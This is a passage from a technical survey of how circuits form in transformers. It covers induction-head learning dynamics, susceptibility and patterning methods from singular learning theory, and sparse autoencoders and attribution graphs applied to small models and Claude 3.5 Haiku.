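Muşat and colleagues then repeated the training, letting only these three numbers change. The loss followed nearly the same course, and the circuit formed slightly sooner. The other 16 numbers are therefore unnecessary, at least for this task. Reddy had earlier proposed a model of an induction head with three equivalent parameters, but put them in by hand. In the new work, they follow from gradient descent on the full set of weights.

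For a stricter version of the task, Muşat and colleagues write the loss as a formula. All the vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, and the repeated item is always the last of the N. Let s be the attention that the final item pays to the right label, divided by the attention it pays to any other position. Then

s = exp(βe^α / (e^α + 2N − 2))

and the loss is

L = γ²(s² + 2N − 1)/(s + 2N − 1)² − 2γs/(s + 2N − 1) + 1.

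The loss depends only on α, β, γ and N. It starts at 1, when α, β and γ are all zero, and approaches 0 when s is very large and γ is 1.

### Why longer contexts take longer

Muşat and colleagues say a number has emerged when it reaches ½. They prove that, in long contexts, γ always emerges first, then β, then α. The time γ takes to emerge grows in proportion to N, and the times for β and α grow as N².

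An untrained attention layer spreads its attention evenly, so it retrieves an average of the whole context. The correct label makes up about 1/(2N) of that average, which produces a weak signal for the output layer to pass it on, and γ grows. The second attention layer must pick out the label that carries a copy of the final item, but the untrained first layer has put only a trace of the item there, also of order 1/N. The signal for β is therefore of order 1/N². The signal for α is zero until β starts to grow, because until then nothing uses what the first layer retrieves.

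While the circuit is still weak and N is large, the equations of Muşat and colleagues simplify to approximately

dγ/dt = (1 − γ)/N,
dβ/dt = γe^α/(2N²),
dα/dt = β × dβ/dt.

The last equation gives α = β²/2, so once γ has settled near 1, a single number describes the rest of the wait. The e^α in the second equation makes growth speed up as α rises, and the wait ends in a sudden jump. At N = 100 and a learning rate of 1, γ reaches ½ at a time of about 70, β at about 9,700 and α at about 17,000. Doubling N doubles the first time and roughly quadruples the other two.

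By this definition, an induction head emerges well before it lowers the loss much. At N = 100, when α reaches ½, the final item puts only about 0.5% of its attention on the right label, and the loss is still 0.995. According to the same equations, the loss drops sharply only at a time of about 25,000. This time is also proportional to N² (roughly 2.5N²), so the law holds for the drop in loss too. Simulations by Muşat and colleagues agreed with the predicted growth, but they used the same three numbers and perpendicular vectors as the proof. They therefore test the mathematics, not whether the law applies to other transformers.

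### Clamping parts of the circuit

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, had already found three similar parts by experiment. They gave two-layer transformers two images of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then a third image to label. Labels changed at random between sequences, so the network had to get the answer from the context. Its accuracy first stalled at about 50%, because it was guessing between the two labels in the context, and then jumped to 99.99%.

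To find out which parts caused the jump, Singh and colleagues clamped some activations throughout training, overwriting them with the values that a finished part of the circuit would produce. The rest of the network then learned as if that part already worked. In a version with one head in the second layer, the transition normally lasted about 200,000 steps, but clamping the first layer's work shortened it to about 75,000. When only the copying of the label to the output was left to learn, the loss fell smoothly, with no plateau. When only the matching step was left, it fell fairly smoothly.

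Singh and colleagues concluded that three subcircuits interact to produce the jump: one retrieves the previous token, one matches and one copies. These correspond roughly to α, β and γ. A simple calculation shows how parts that learn smoothly on their own can produce a sudden jump together. Suppose a network's output is the product abc, its target is 1, and all three factors start at 0.1. With the loss ½(abc − 1)², a grows at the rate bc(1 − abc), which is only about 0.01 at first because b and c are small. If b and c are clamped at 1, the rate is 1 − a, which starts at 0.9, and a approaches its target without delay. By symmetry, the same is true of b and c when the other two factors are clamped.

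Clamping also showed why some datasets delay the jump. Training on more kinds of characters slowed the matching subcircuit but not the copying one, and training on more labels did the reverse. Because each subcircuit learns much faster alone than the full circuit does, Singh and colleagues suggest that researchers could use short clamped runs to predict how a change in the data would shift the jump. The three-number theory cannot represent either effect, because its items and labels are new in every sequence.

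Several heads can also contribute to the task in the same network. In a network with eight second-layer heads, the strongest head reached about 98% accuracy when the other seven were switched off, and those seven together did about as well when the strongest was switched off. Each head could learn the task alone, though more slowly. A theory of such a network would need variables for each head, or sums over heads that form a closed system.

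### Random starting weights and competing circuits

The same pattern can form without zero starting weights. Muşat and colleagues also trained a more standard two-layer attention network, with random starting weights and a common training algorithm, and its final weights showed the pattern with some noise.

*Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (Musat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to a broad class of tasks in which the answer depends on short blocks of tokens somewhere in the context. Tokens are now fixed symbols that can have usual partners, as "Turing" often follows "Alan". Rotations no longer apply, so the proof instead assumes that swapping one pair of partners for another leaves the data's statistics unchanged. For two attention layers with one head each, it gives a 28-dimensional space. Weights that start in this space never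 leave it if training follows the average gradient.

In experiments, weights that started outside the space moved toward it, though the proof does not show that this will happen. Learning was concentrated in four of the 28 directions. Three form the induction head, and the fourth, δ, stores the usual partners. Training confined to these four directions closely matched unrestricted training.

Memorization usually comes first and slows the induction head down. Let r be the fraction of questions about rare tokens, which have no usual partner, and let v be the fraction of the remaining questions where the usual partner is wrong. Once the network has memorized the partners, the gradient that builds the induction head shrinks to a fraction

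r + (1 − r)v

of its former size. If r and v are both 0.1, only 19% remains. Repeating the relevant pair several times in a long context has the opposite effect, and multiplies the gradient by the number of repetitions.

In a transformer with three layers of one head each, an induction circuit can use any two of the layers, and the starting weights determine which of the three possible circuits forms. Musat and colleagues varied two starting values and found regions where different circuits formed, some with sharp boundaries between them. A large starting value did not always favor the circuit it belonged to. One circuit seemed to benefit when a component of another started large, perhaps because that component hindered the third. Predicting which circuit will form therefore requires tracking all three together.

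The order in which the parts form may not be general either. *Unveiling Induction Heads* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2024) analyzes a transformer with a feed-forward layer, trained on sequences in which each token depends on several earlier ones. The feed-forward layer first learns which earlier tokens matter, then each head in the first attention layer comes to attend to one of them, and the second attention layer develops last. In the three-number theory, the second attention layer develops before the first. The difference could come from the task, the architecture or the way each analysis divides training into stages.

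### Natural text

Natural language lacks the symmetries these proofs rely on. Swapping "Alan Turing" and "New York" throughout a library would change its statistics, because the two names occur at different rates and near different words. The 2026 theory also assumes that token vectors are perpendicular and that the matrices carrying each head's output stay fixed during training. The transformers were trained on artificial sequences, so it remains open whether a few such numbers would form a closed system on real text.

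The timing of induction heads on real text does follow a simple rule, though it contains no variables for the circuit. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, fitted a formula to 35 models with between 50 million and 7 billion parameters. If each training step uses B passages of C tokens, induction heads begin to form after about

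e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

steps. When Aoyama and colleagues fitted the formula to some of the models and tested it on the rest, it explained 77% to 93% of the variation in timing. The number of parameters made no significant difference. This is at least consistent with the three-number theory, where D drops out.

Context length, however, has the opposite effect from the one the theory predicts. With 16 passages per step, raising the context from 256 to 1,024 tokens lowers the formula's prediction from about 6,600 steps to about 2,800, whereas the theory's N² law would make the wait 16 times longer. Part of the reason is that a longer passage of real text supplies more predictions to learn from at each step and more repeated pairs of words. In the minimal task, the network answers one question per sequence and only one pair is relevant, so a longer context adds only distractors. Aoyama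 and colleagues give a similar explanation for their disagreement with another study of an artificial recall task. Measured in tokens, the wait does grow with context length, from about 27 million to 46 million in this example, but much more slowly than N².

Aoyama and colleagues also controlled how often a token reappeared in a passage and how often the same token followed it as before. Induction heads formed when tokens reappeared 10% of the time and were followed by the same token in 90% of those cases. They did not form when the two percentages were reversed, although the number of repeated pairs was the same. A theory for natural text would therefore need at least two control parameters to describe repetition.

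The sudden jump does not seem to require special training examples. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) measured which examples contributed most to induction heads and found them spread evenly over training. The heads kept developing even when the researchers blocked 95% of the examples during their rapid formation. This fits the theory's account of the plateau, where β grows steadily long before the loss drops.

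Real language models also spread the circuit across more heads than the theory includes. In the small model in *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025), the circuit includes two heads that attend to the previous token, two induction heads and one head that attends to the current token. The minimal theory has no counterpart to this last head, and applying it to this model would require showing how the strengths of the other heads combine into numbers like α and β.

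## Susceptibilities: how a small language model's circuits respond to its data

The three-number theory relies on symmetries that some data, such as ordinary text, lack. For such data, researchers can instead measure how each part of a network would respond to a small change in the training data. Physicists call this kind of response a susceptibility.

### A magnet in a weak field

With an outside field H, the magnet's mean-field law becomes m = tanh((m + H)/T). Above the critical temperature of 1, a weak field produces only a small magnetization. Since tanh x is close to x when x is small, m is then about (m + H)/T, which gives

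m ≈ H/(T − 1).

The susceptibility is the rate at which m grows with H, here 1/(T − 1). It is 1 at T = 2 and 10 at T = 1.1, so the magnet responds more strongly as it approaches its transition.

Physicists can also find the susceptibility without applying a field, by measuring how much the magnetization fluctuates. This works because a field makes some states more likely, and the magnet already visits those states by chance. For example, a single spin that points up and down equally often has a variance of 1, and dividing this by the temperature T gives 1/T. In a field H, the spin's average is tanh(H/T), which also grows at the rate 1/T when the field is weak. The same rule holds for the total magnetization of a magnet.

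### Averages over nearby weights

Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, applied this idea to neural networks. A trained network has a single setting of its weights, w*, which does not fluctuate. They therefore imagine a cloud of settings around it, in which each setting w has a probability proportional to

exp(−nβL(w) − ½γ|w − w*|²).

The first term favors settings with a low loss L, and nβ acts like one over the temperature. The second term keeps the cloud near the trained network. For any quantity φ that depends on the weights, ⟨φ⟩ is its average over the cloud.

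The training data take the place of the magnetic field. Suppose computer code replaces a small fraction h of the data, and let ΔL(w) be the loss on code minus the loss on the original data. The susceptibility is the rate at which ⟨φ⟩ changes with h, divided by nβ. As in the magnet, it follows from fluctuations in the original cloud:

χ = −Cov(φ, ΔL).

For example, suppose the cloud contains only two settings, equally likely. In the first, φ is 1 and ΔL is 0.2. In the second, φ is 3 and ΔL is −0.2. The covariance is −0.2, so χ is 0.2. With nβ = 30, the value Baker and colleagues used, replacing 1% of the data should raise ⟨φ⟩ by 30 × 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.06. Calculating the change directly gives the same result. The replacement raises the probability of the second setting from 50% to 53%, which moves ⟨φ⟩ from 2 to 2.06.

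To study an attention head, Baker and colleagues let φ be the rise in loss when only that head's weights change. They also shift the data toward a single token in its context, which gives a susceptibility for every pair of head and token. They then subtract each head's average. A negative result means changes that damage the head also tend to make the token less likely, so the head normally supports that token, while a positive result means the head normally suppresses it.

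### The local learning coefficient

The average rise in loss over the cloud, multiplied by nβ, is an estimate of the local learning coefficient λ. The coefficient comes from singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which many settings of the weights compute the same function. Near a solution, the volume of weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum shrinks roughly as ε^λ.

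If two networks have one weight each and their losses are w² and w⁴, keeping the loss below 0.0001 requires the weight to stay within 0.01 of zero in the first network and within 0.1 in the second. Making the limit 10,000 times smaller shrinks the first range a hundredfold and the second only tenfold. The sharper minimum, w², therefore has λ = ½, and the flatter one, w⁴, has λ = ¼.

Steepness alone does not change λ, which is also ½ for a loss of 100w². A weight that never affects the loss adds nothing to λ. The network with two weights whose product had to equal 2 has λ = ½ rather than 1, because its weights can move along a curve without changing the loss.

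In Bayesian inference, the probability of a solution depends on both its loss and the volume of good weights around it. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, use Watanabe's formula for the free energy of a solution after n training examples, which is approximately

nL + λ log n.

A lower free energy means a higher probability. As in the magnet, a term for energy competes with a term for entropy. If two solutions have the same loss, the one with the lower λ is more probable. Suppose solution A has λ = 10 and solution B has λ = 12. With equal losses, Bayesian inference favors A by a factor of about n², or a million for 1,000 examples. If B's loss is lower by 0.01, A is still about 45 times more probable at 1,000 examples, but B is far more probable at 10,000.

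### The induction circuit as a pattern of responses

Baker and colleagues studied the same 3-million-parameter transformer as in *Embryology of a Language Model*. It has two layers of eight attention heads and no feed-forward layers. They sampled 20,000 tokens from each of several kinds of text, including code, patents and legal opinions, and arranged the susceptibilities in a response matrix with one row per token and one column per head. They then used principal component analysis to find the combinations of heads that account for most of the variation among tokens. They analyzed the two layers separately.

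| Component | Share of variation, first layer | Share of variation, second layer | Main contrast among tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.3% | 99.1% | Word endings against word beginnings and spaces |
| 2 | 1.8% | 0.4% | Word endings against repeated sequences |
| 3 | 0.7% | 0.1% | Closing brackets against other tokens |

All the heads respond similarly along the first component, which seems to reflect how the model divides text into words. The second component has positive weights on the five heads of the induction circuit, which researchers had already identified by switching heads off, and negative weights on the other 11. The induction heads help continue a repeated sequence, while the other heads tend to suppress the continuation. The same division appeared in all four training runs that Baker and colleagues examined. The third component is less clear, but three of the five heads with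 positive weights were already known to help match brackets.

The second component weights some heads positively and others negatively, much as the order parameter of an antiferromagnet does with spins. The analysis produced this grouping without being given the groups in advance. However, the component accounts for less than 2% of the variation despite its importance, so someone who did not already know about induction heads might have overlooked it.

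In the heads and texts that Baker and colleagues compared, susceptibilities also had almost no correlation across tokens with the effects of switching a head off. They take this as a sign that susceptibilities add new information, but it also means that switching heads off does not confirm the susceptibilities. A more direct test is to change the training data and retrain the model.

Larger models have many more such patterns. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) grouped tokens with similar susceptibilities in Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million parameters, and found 510 interpretable clusters. According to Wang and Murfet, about half of these clusters match features that sparse autoencoders found in a model five times as large.

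### Choosing data to change a circuit

Wang and Murfet reverse the calculation, which they call patterning. Let μ be the list of averages ⟨φ⟩, one for each head, and let h be the list of changes in how much each piece of data counts. For small changes,

dμ = χ dh,

where χ is now the whole response matrix, and a constant factor has been left out. To produce a desired change dμ, they calculate the smallest change in the data that achieves it:

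dh = χ⁺ dμ.

The matrix χ⁺ is the pseudoinverse of χ, which reverses its effect as far as possible.

Suppose there are two heads and two kinds of text, and each kind affects a different head with strength 2 and the other with strength 1. Raising both heads' averages by 0.1 takes 0.033 more of each kind of text, because their effects add up. Raising one average by 0.1 and lowering the other by 0.1 takes 0.1 more of one kind and 0.1 less of the other. Combinations of averages that respond weakly to the data therefore take larger changes in the data to shift, and some may be impossible to shift.

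To target the induction circuit, Wang and Murfet changed how much each token counted in the loss, according to its score on the second component. Tokens most closely tied to the circuit counted zero, one, two or four times as much as usual, and they trained four models with each weighting.

With a weight of zero, induction heads almost entirely failed to form, and the heads' susceptibility to repeated sequences was about a tenth of normal. With weights of two and four, the circuit formed earlier and ended up stronger. Normally trained models had one or sometimes two induction heads, while those with a weight of four often had three. In one model of each kind, the second component's share of the variation was 0.98% with a weight of zero, 2.96% with normal training, 2.88% with a weight of two and 2.16% with a weight of four. This share is a poor measure of the circuit's strength, because it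 did not rise above its normal level when the circuit was stronger.

The experiment confirms that the second component is connected to the circuit. It is weaker evidence that susceptibilities are needed to choose the data, because a simple search for repeated pairs of words would probably have found many of the same tokens. Removing the tokens also somewhat changed the heads' responses to numbers, parts of words and opening brackets, so the intervention was not perfectly precise.

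### Two algorithms with perfect training scores

In a second experiment, the local learning coefficient helped Wang and Murfet influence which of two algorithms a model learned. The task, from earlier work by Li and colleagues, is to decide whether a sequence of parentheses is correctly nested, like (()), or not, like )(.

The training data contain no sequences like )(, which have equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses in the wrong order. A model can therefore get every training example right either by checking the nesting or by just counting the parentheses. Testing the model on the excluded sequences shows which algorithm it learned. A model that checks nesting rejects them, so its accuracy is close to 1, while a model that counts accepts them, so its accuracy is close to 0.

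Both algorithms have almost zero training loss, so under the theory the one with the lower λ should be favored. Wang and Murfet measured how 1,024 training examples affected λ in models of each kind. Examples such as `(())))`, which would be correctly nested without the last two parentheses, raised λ most for models that check nesting. A second group, which raised λ most for models that count, included sequences such as `)())`, where the numbers of opening and closing parentheses differ by two.

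They then made two new training sets, each with many more examples from one of these groups, and trained 100 models on each:

| Training data | Mean accuracy on the excluded sequences |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 |
| More examples like (()))) | 0.004 |
| More examples like )()) | 0.497 |

With more examples like (()))), all 100 models learned to count, while with more examples like )()), more models learned to check nesting. Both algorithms reject all of the added examples, so the new data gave no evidence about which rule was correct. That makes this result more surprising than the one for induction heads.

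The theory's explanation for this was only half right. Adding examples like (()))) raised λ for models that check nesting and left it almost unchanged for models that count, as predicted. Adding examples like )()) should have raised λ for models that count, but it lowered λ for both kinds, and by more for those that check nesting, so the difference in λ between them still moved in the intended direction. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change in the data was too large for a linear formula.

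### Sampling the cloud

All these measurements depend on sampling the cloud of nearby weights with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which is gradient descent with random noise added at each step. Baker and colleagues call the quality of this sampling their main limitation, because the effect of the sampler's settings on the results is poorly understood.

Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, found that with standard settings, the sampler moved each weight in Pythia-1B by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions. The samples therefore did not describe the neighborhood of the trained network. When they held the weights close enough to preserve the predictions, the samples reflected only the term that held the weights there, not the loss. It is unclear how much this problem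 affects the 3-million-parameter model.

Ji and colleagues then restricted their measurements to weights that preserve the predictions. They compared the results with a circuit for closing brackets, which they had found by intervening on 144 attention heads and feed-forward layers. The estimates of λ for these components had a rank correlation of 0.64 with the effect of switching each one off. On brackets in natural text, where they had not identified the circuit, the correlation was only 0.16.

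They also followed a closely related count of constrained directions through training. Changes in this count correlated with changes in the effect of switching a component off at 0.47 outside the circuit, but only 0.09 inside it. A component can become more important by growing along directions that the data already constrain, without changing the count. At least in this model, then, the local learning coefficient would be a poor order parameter for circuit formation.

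### Bayesian inference and actual training

Singular learning theory describes Bayesian inference, but engineers train networks by gradient descent. Wang and Murfet acknowledge that the two may not favor the same solutions. Their retraining experiments support a connection between them, but the original parentheses task shows its limits, because the same data produced models of both kinds, depending on the random starting weights and the order of the examples. With so much data, Bayesian inference would put nearly all the probability on one algorithm unless the two algorithms had almost equal values of λ.

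Truong (2026), in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, measured responses in actual training instead. Truong trained small transformers on addition modulo 97, tripled the weight decay for 200 steps at various points, and then let training continue. The response after 500 steps had a reliability of 0.93, where 1 would mean that repeated trials always agree.

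Fifteen measurements of the weights, activations and gradients helped predict how a network's response would vary over its own training run. But they did not reliably identify networks from other runs that would respond in the same way, which closed variables should be able to do. Truong did not test susceptibilities, so it is not known whether they would do better.

The magnet also shows why linear response can fail near a transition. At T = 1, a field of 0.01 produces a magnetization of about 0.3, and a field one eighth as strong still produces half as much, so the ratio of magnetization to field changes with the strength of the field. Induction heads form abruptly, so a susceptibility measured before they appear may not predict the effect of even a modest change in the data. *Broken Ergodicity and the Violation of the Fluctuation-Dissipation Theorem Lead to Generalization* (2026) finds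 a related problem in a theoretical model of learning. Without regularization, the model can enter a regime far from equilibrium, where its susceptibility is no longer well defined.

No law predicts a network's response matrix the way a magnet's law predicts its susceptibility at every temperature, so researchers have to measure the matrix again whenever the network changes substantially. The relation dμ = χ dh can predict the effect of a small change in the data, but not how μ develops during training.

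### Larger and different models

The measurements are expensive. Baker and colleagues spent about $5,000 to measure one checkpoint of a model with 1.4 billion parameters, and the induction experiment of Wang and Murfet used roughly 500 times as much computation as training their small model once.

Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, tested the method on data with a natural control parameter. They trained a 15-million-parameter transformer to generate 16-by-16 grids in which the occupied cells had to form a path from bottom to top. The control parameter was the probability that a cell is occupied. Susceptibilities suggested that sparser grids would make the path rule easier to learn. New models did learn it faster when sparse grids were more common in the data, and more slowly when dense grids were more common.

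*Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) reports the largest test so far, on a reward model with 9 billion parameters. A reward model scores chatbot answers so that other models can learn from the scores, and it often prefers long, heavily formatted answers even when a plainer one is better. They calculated new weights for 74,508 training examples and retrained the model. Its accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6% on comparisons where the worse answer had the more elaborate style, but fell from 87.6% to 73.6% where the better answer did. Overall accuracy hardly changed. Weighting examples by length alone worked much less well.

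The new weights had one harmful side effect. On a set of sensitive requests that a chatbot should answer, the model's accuracy fell from 96% to 52% in cases where the better answer also had the more elaborate style. Wang, Donoway and Murfet traced most of this drop to 2,112 training examples in which a long answer was preferred to a short refusal. The method had reduced the influence of these examples, and restoring their influence raised accuracy to 83%.

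The same weights also pass a partial test of invariance. Without new measurements, they raised accuracy on the difficult comparisons by 16.0 percentage points in a related model with 2 billion parameters and 13.6 points in one with 27 billion. In Llama 3.1 8B, a model from a different family, the gain was only 2.8 points.

The changes in this experiment were far too large for the linear formula to predict their size. Wang, Donoway and Murfet used it only to choose the direction of the change and found a suitable strength by trial and error. Their variables were losses on parts of a benchmark, not the responses of attention heads. The experiment therefore shows that susceptibilities can guide the choice of training data for a large model, but the evidence that they can control a particular circuit still comes from the model with 3 million parameters.

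## Sparse autoencoder features and circuit graphs in large language models

Susceptibilities describe parts of a network that its designers defined, such as attention heads. The features of a large language model mostly don't coincide with such parts, so researchers first have to find the features. Sparse autoencoders break a layer's activations into features, and attribution graphs trace how features combine to produce an answer. Researchers have used these tools on commercial chatbots, so this work is the most direct large-scale test of whether features can serve as collective variables.

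### More features than dimensions

A layer with m units has room for only m perpendicular directions, but a language model may need to represent far more than m properties of text. Most of these properties are rare. For example, few words refer to Martin Luther King. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that this rarity lets a network store more features than it has dimensions, in overlapping directions. They call this superposition.

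Their toy model receives a list x of n features. Each feature is zero with probability S, called its sparsity, and otherwise has a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the n features into m numbers, where m is smaller than n, and then tries to recover them:

h = Wx, x′ = max(0, Wᵀh + b).

The loss is the average of Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − xᵢ′)², where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i. Column i of the matrix W is the direction that represents feature i. Its length is close to 1 if the network represents the feature and close to 0 if it doesn't.

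The simplest case has two features and one dimension. Let p = 1 − S be the probability that a feature is active, and let the importances be 1 and I, with I less than 1. One option, W = (1, 0), keeps the first feature and always outputs the average value of the second. Its loss is I(p/3 − p²/4), the second feature's variance times its importance. The other option, W = (1, −1), stores the two features in opposite directions. When only one feature is active, max(0, ·) removes the interference, so the network recovers both values exactly. When both are active, they partly cancel. With b = 0, the average loss over all inputs is (1 + I)p²/6.

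Suppose I = 0.5. If each feature is active 10% of the time, dropping the second gives a loss of 0.015 and storing both gives 0.0025. If each is active 80% of the time, dropping the second gives 0.053 and storing both gives 0.16. The two losses are equal at p = 4I/(5I + 2), or about 0.44. As p falls past this value, the best W jumps from (1, 0) to (1, −1). This is a first-order transition, like the one Rubin and colleagues derived for Fourier features. Sparsity and importance are the control parameters, and the length of a feature's direction acts as an order parameter. Elhage and colleagues found similarly sharp boundaries when they trained networks across a range of sparsities and importances.

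With five features and two dimensions, the network stores only the two most important features if all five are always active. At 80% sparsity it stores four, in two opposite pairs, and at 90% it stores all five, arranged as a pentagon. In larger networks, doubling the dimensions doubles the number of features stored, and the total number of features hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the number of dimensions.

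Elhage and colleagues caution that it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks. Even some toy models lack the sharp boundary. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) mostly found no clear phase change in networks divided into several specialized subnetworks. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) distinguishes partial representation, where directions overlap but the network still drops some features, from full representation, where it keeps them all. The toy model's designers, like those of the solvable networks, know the list x from the start, but nobody has such a list for a language model.

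### Recovering features with a dictionary

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the list from the activations alone. Here x is a layer's activation vector, and the autoencoder computes

f = σ(Ex + e), x̂ = Df + d.

The function σ sets most entries of f to zero. The entries that remain are the values of the active features, and each column of the matrix D is the direction of one feature. Training adjusts E, D, e and d to minimize

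|x − x̂|² + λ Σ fᵢ,

where the first term rewards accurate reconstruction and the second penalizes active features. (This is one common form of the penalty, used with feature directions of length 1.) The number of columns in D is the dictionary size, which the researcher chooses.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) compared eight dictionaries for one layer of GPT-2 Small, an early language model whose activation vectors have 768 numbers. To test a dictionary, researchers replace the layer's activations with the dictionary's reconstruction of them and measure how well the model still predicts text. On the scale below, replacing the activations with their average scores 0%, and the original model scores 100%.

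| Dictionary size | Active features per token | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35 | 87.6% |
| 1,536 | 40 | 91.5% |
| 6,144 | 44 | 94.9% |
| 49,152 | 42 | 96.7% |
| 98,304 | 44 | 97.0% |

The first doubling of the dictionary closes about a third of the remaining gap, and the last closes only about a tenth.

The largest dictionary describes one token with about 44 feature values instead of 768 activations. Different tokens need different features, however, whereas the magnet's law uses the same variable for every microstate. The dictionary also has 128 times as many features as the layer has activations, so it is not a coarse-graining in the usual sense.

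### A substitute model built from features

A sparse autoencoder describes the state of a layer but not how the model computes the next state. To study that computation, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda used transcoders, which can replace a transformer's feed-forward layers. These layers sit between the attention layers and process each token separately. A transcoder is wider than the feed-forward layer it replaces, but few of its units are active at once. It learns to predict the layer's output from the layer's input.

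Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, extended this to a cross-layer transcoder, whose features read from one layer and contribute to the outputs of that feed-forward layer and all later ones. If x(k) is the input at layer k, the features there have the values

a(k) = σ(E(k) x(k)),

and the predicted output of feed-forward layer ℓ is the sum of D(k→ℓ) a(k) over all layers k up to ℓ. Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The largest one for the research model had 10 million features, of which 88 were active on an average token, and its reconstruction error was about 11.5%. The largest one for Haiku had 30 million features, with 235 active, and an error of 21.7%.

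Replacing every feed-forward layer in this way produces a replacement model. This tests closure, because features and attention then have to compute the answer from the prompt without any correction from the original feed-forward layers. The largest replacement model for the 18-layer network chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. These included only prompts that the original completed correctly with less than 80% confidence, so agreement would probably be higher on easier text. But errors accumulate, because each layer's error changes the input to the next layer.

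### The graph for one prompt

To explain a particular answer, Ameisen and colleagues build a more accurate substitute, called a local replacement model. They run the original model on the prompt and record how much each token attends to the others, the factors used to rescale activations, and the transcoder's error at every layer and token. They then hold the attention and rescaling factors fixed and add the errors back as constants, so the substitute reproduces the original's output exactly. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that this match holds only on that prompt, because the error terms differ for every input.

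Holding these quantities fixed makes the direct influence of one feature on another linear. If source feature s has the value a, its contribution to target feature t is

A = a × w,

where w adds up all the direct routes from the output direction of s to the input direction of t, including routes through attention heads. For example, suppose a "Texas" feature has the value 2 and a weight of 0.6 to a feature that promotes the word "Austin". It contributes 1.2. If a "capital" feature contributes 0.5 and an error term contributes −0.2, the total input is 1.5, and the target feature is active if this exceeds its threshold.

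An attribution graph shows these contributions as arrows. Its nodes are the active features, the prompt tokens, the error terms and the possible next tokens. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so Ameisen and colleagues prune the nodes and arrows with the least influence on the answer. This typically removes about 90% of the nodes and reduces the behavior explained by about 20%. They then group features with similar roles by hand.

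*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one example, the model correctly completed "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to promote "Austin". The graph also has a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to use both two-step reasoning and a memorized shortcut.

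### How much the features account for

Two scores measure how much of a graph depends on uninterpretable error terms, and *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) defines both. Completeness is the share of each node's input that comes from features or tokens rather than errors, averaged across nodes, with influential nodes weighted more heavily. Replacement is the share of influence on the answer that can be traced back to the prompt entirely through features.

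Suppose the answer gets 80% of its input from one feature and 20% from an error term, and that feature gets 75% of its input from the prompt and 25% from another error term. The replacement score is 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. Completeness is the average of the two explained shares, weighted by influence, which is 1 for the answer and 0.8 for the feature. This gives (1 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.75)/1.8, or about 0.78. Replacement is lower because a path counts only if every step is explained, so long chains of reasoning are harder to account for.

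For one prompt from a patent document, Ameisen and colleagues report a completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61, so 39% of the influence on the answer came from error terms. With separate transcoders for each layer, completeness was almost the same (0.78), but the replacement score was only 0.37. *CLT-Forge* (2026), an open-source library for training cross-layer transcoders, reports scores of about 0.95 and 0.8 on GPT-2 and the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. These models are much smaller than commercial chatbots, so the higher scores may not hold for larger models.

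Pruning lowers the scores further. For another prompt, completeness fell from 0.87 for a graph with 236 nodes to 0.70 with 55 nodes and 0.58 with 27. A graph small enough to understand quickly therefore leaves out a large part of the computation.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they say their published examples are a biased sample of successes. In one failure, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a request, written in scrambled spelling and capitals, for malicious software. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the graph could not show what had triggered the refusal. The transcoder had probably seen little text like this in training. Such failures can be important because an auditor looking for rare, dangerous behavior would often have to work with unusual prompts.

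### Testing the graphs by intervention

A graph describes a substitute model, so researchers check it by changing features in the original model. In the Dallas example, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features and activated California features, and the model answered "Sacramento". Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but left the features for naming a capital largely unaffected, as the graph predicted.

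An arithmetic example allows a more exact test. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku works out the last digit along one path and the approximate size of the sum along others. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed features for the final 6 of 36, the model answered 98 instead of 95. When they suppressed features for the final 9 of 59, it answered 91. Adding the remaining 9 to itself would explain the 8 in the first answer, but adding the remaining 6 to itself would give 92 in the second. The graph correctly predicted that the last digit would change, but not what it would change to.

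These experiments are also not fully independent of the graphs. While attention is fixed, the direct effect of one feature on the next is nearly certain to match the graph, because both use the same linear weights. The experiments therefore mainly test whether effects continue as predicted over several steps. The researchers often had to push features well below zero to change an answer, and they usually chose the range of layers where the intervention worked best.

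Broader tests gave mixed results. Across 20 prompts, the graph's estimate of how much one feature influences another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of switching the first feature off. Ameisen and colleagues also made the same change in the original model and the local replacement model and compared the responses. One layer later, the responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means identical directions. The differences grew substantially over more layers, as one would expect if the variables were only approximately closed.

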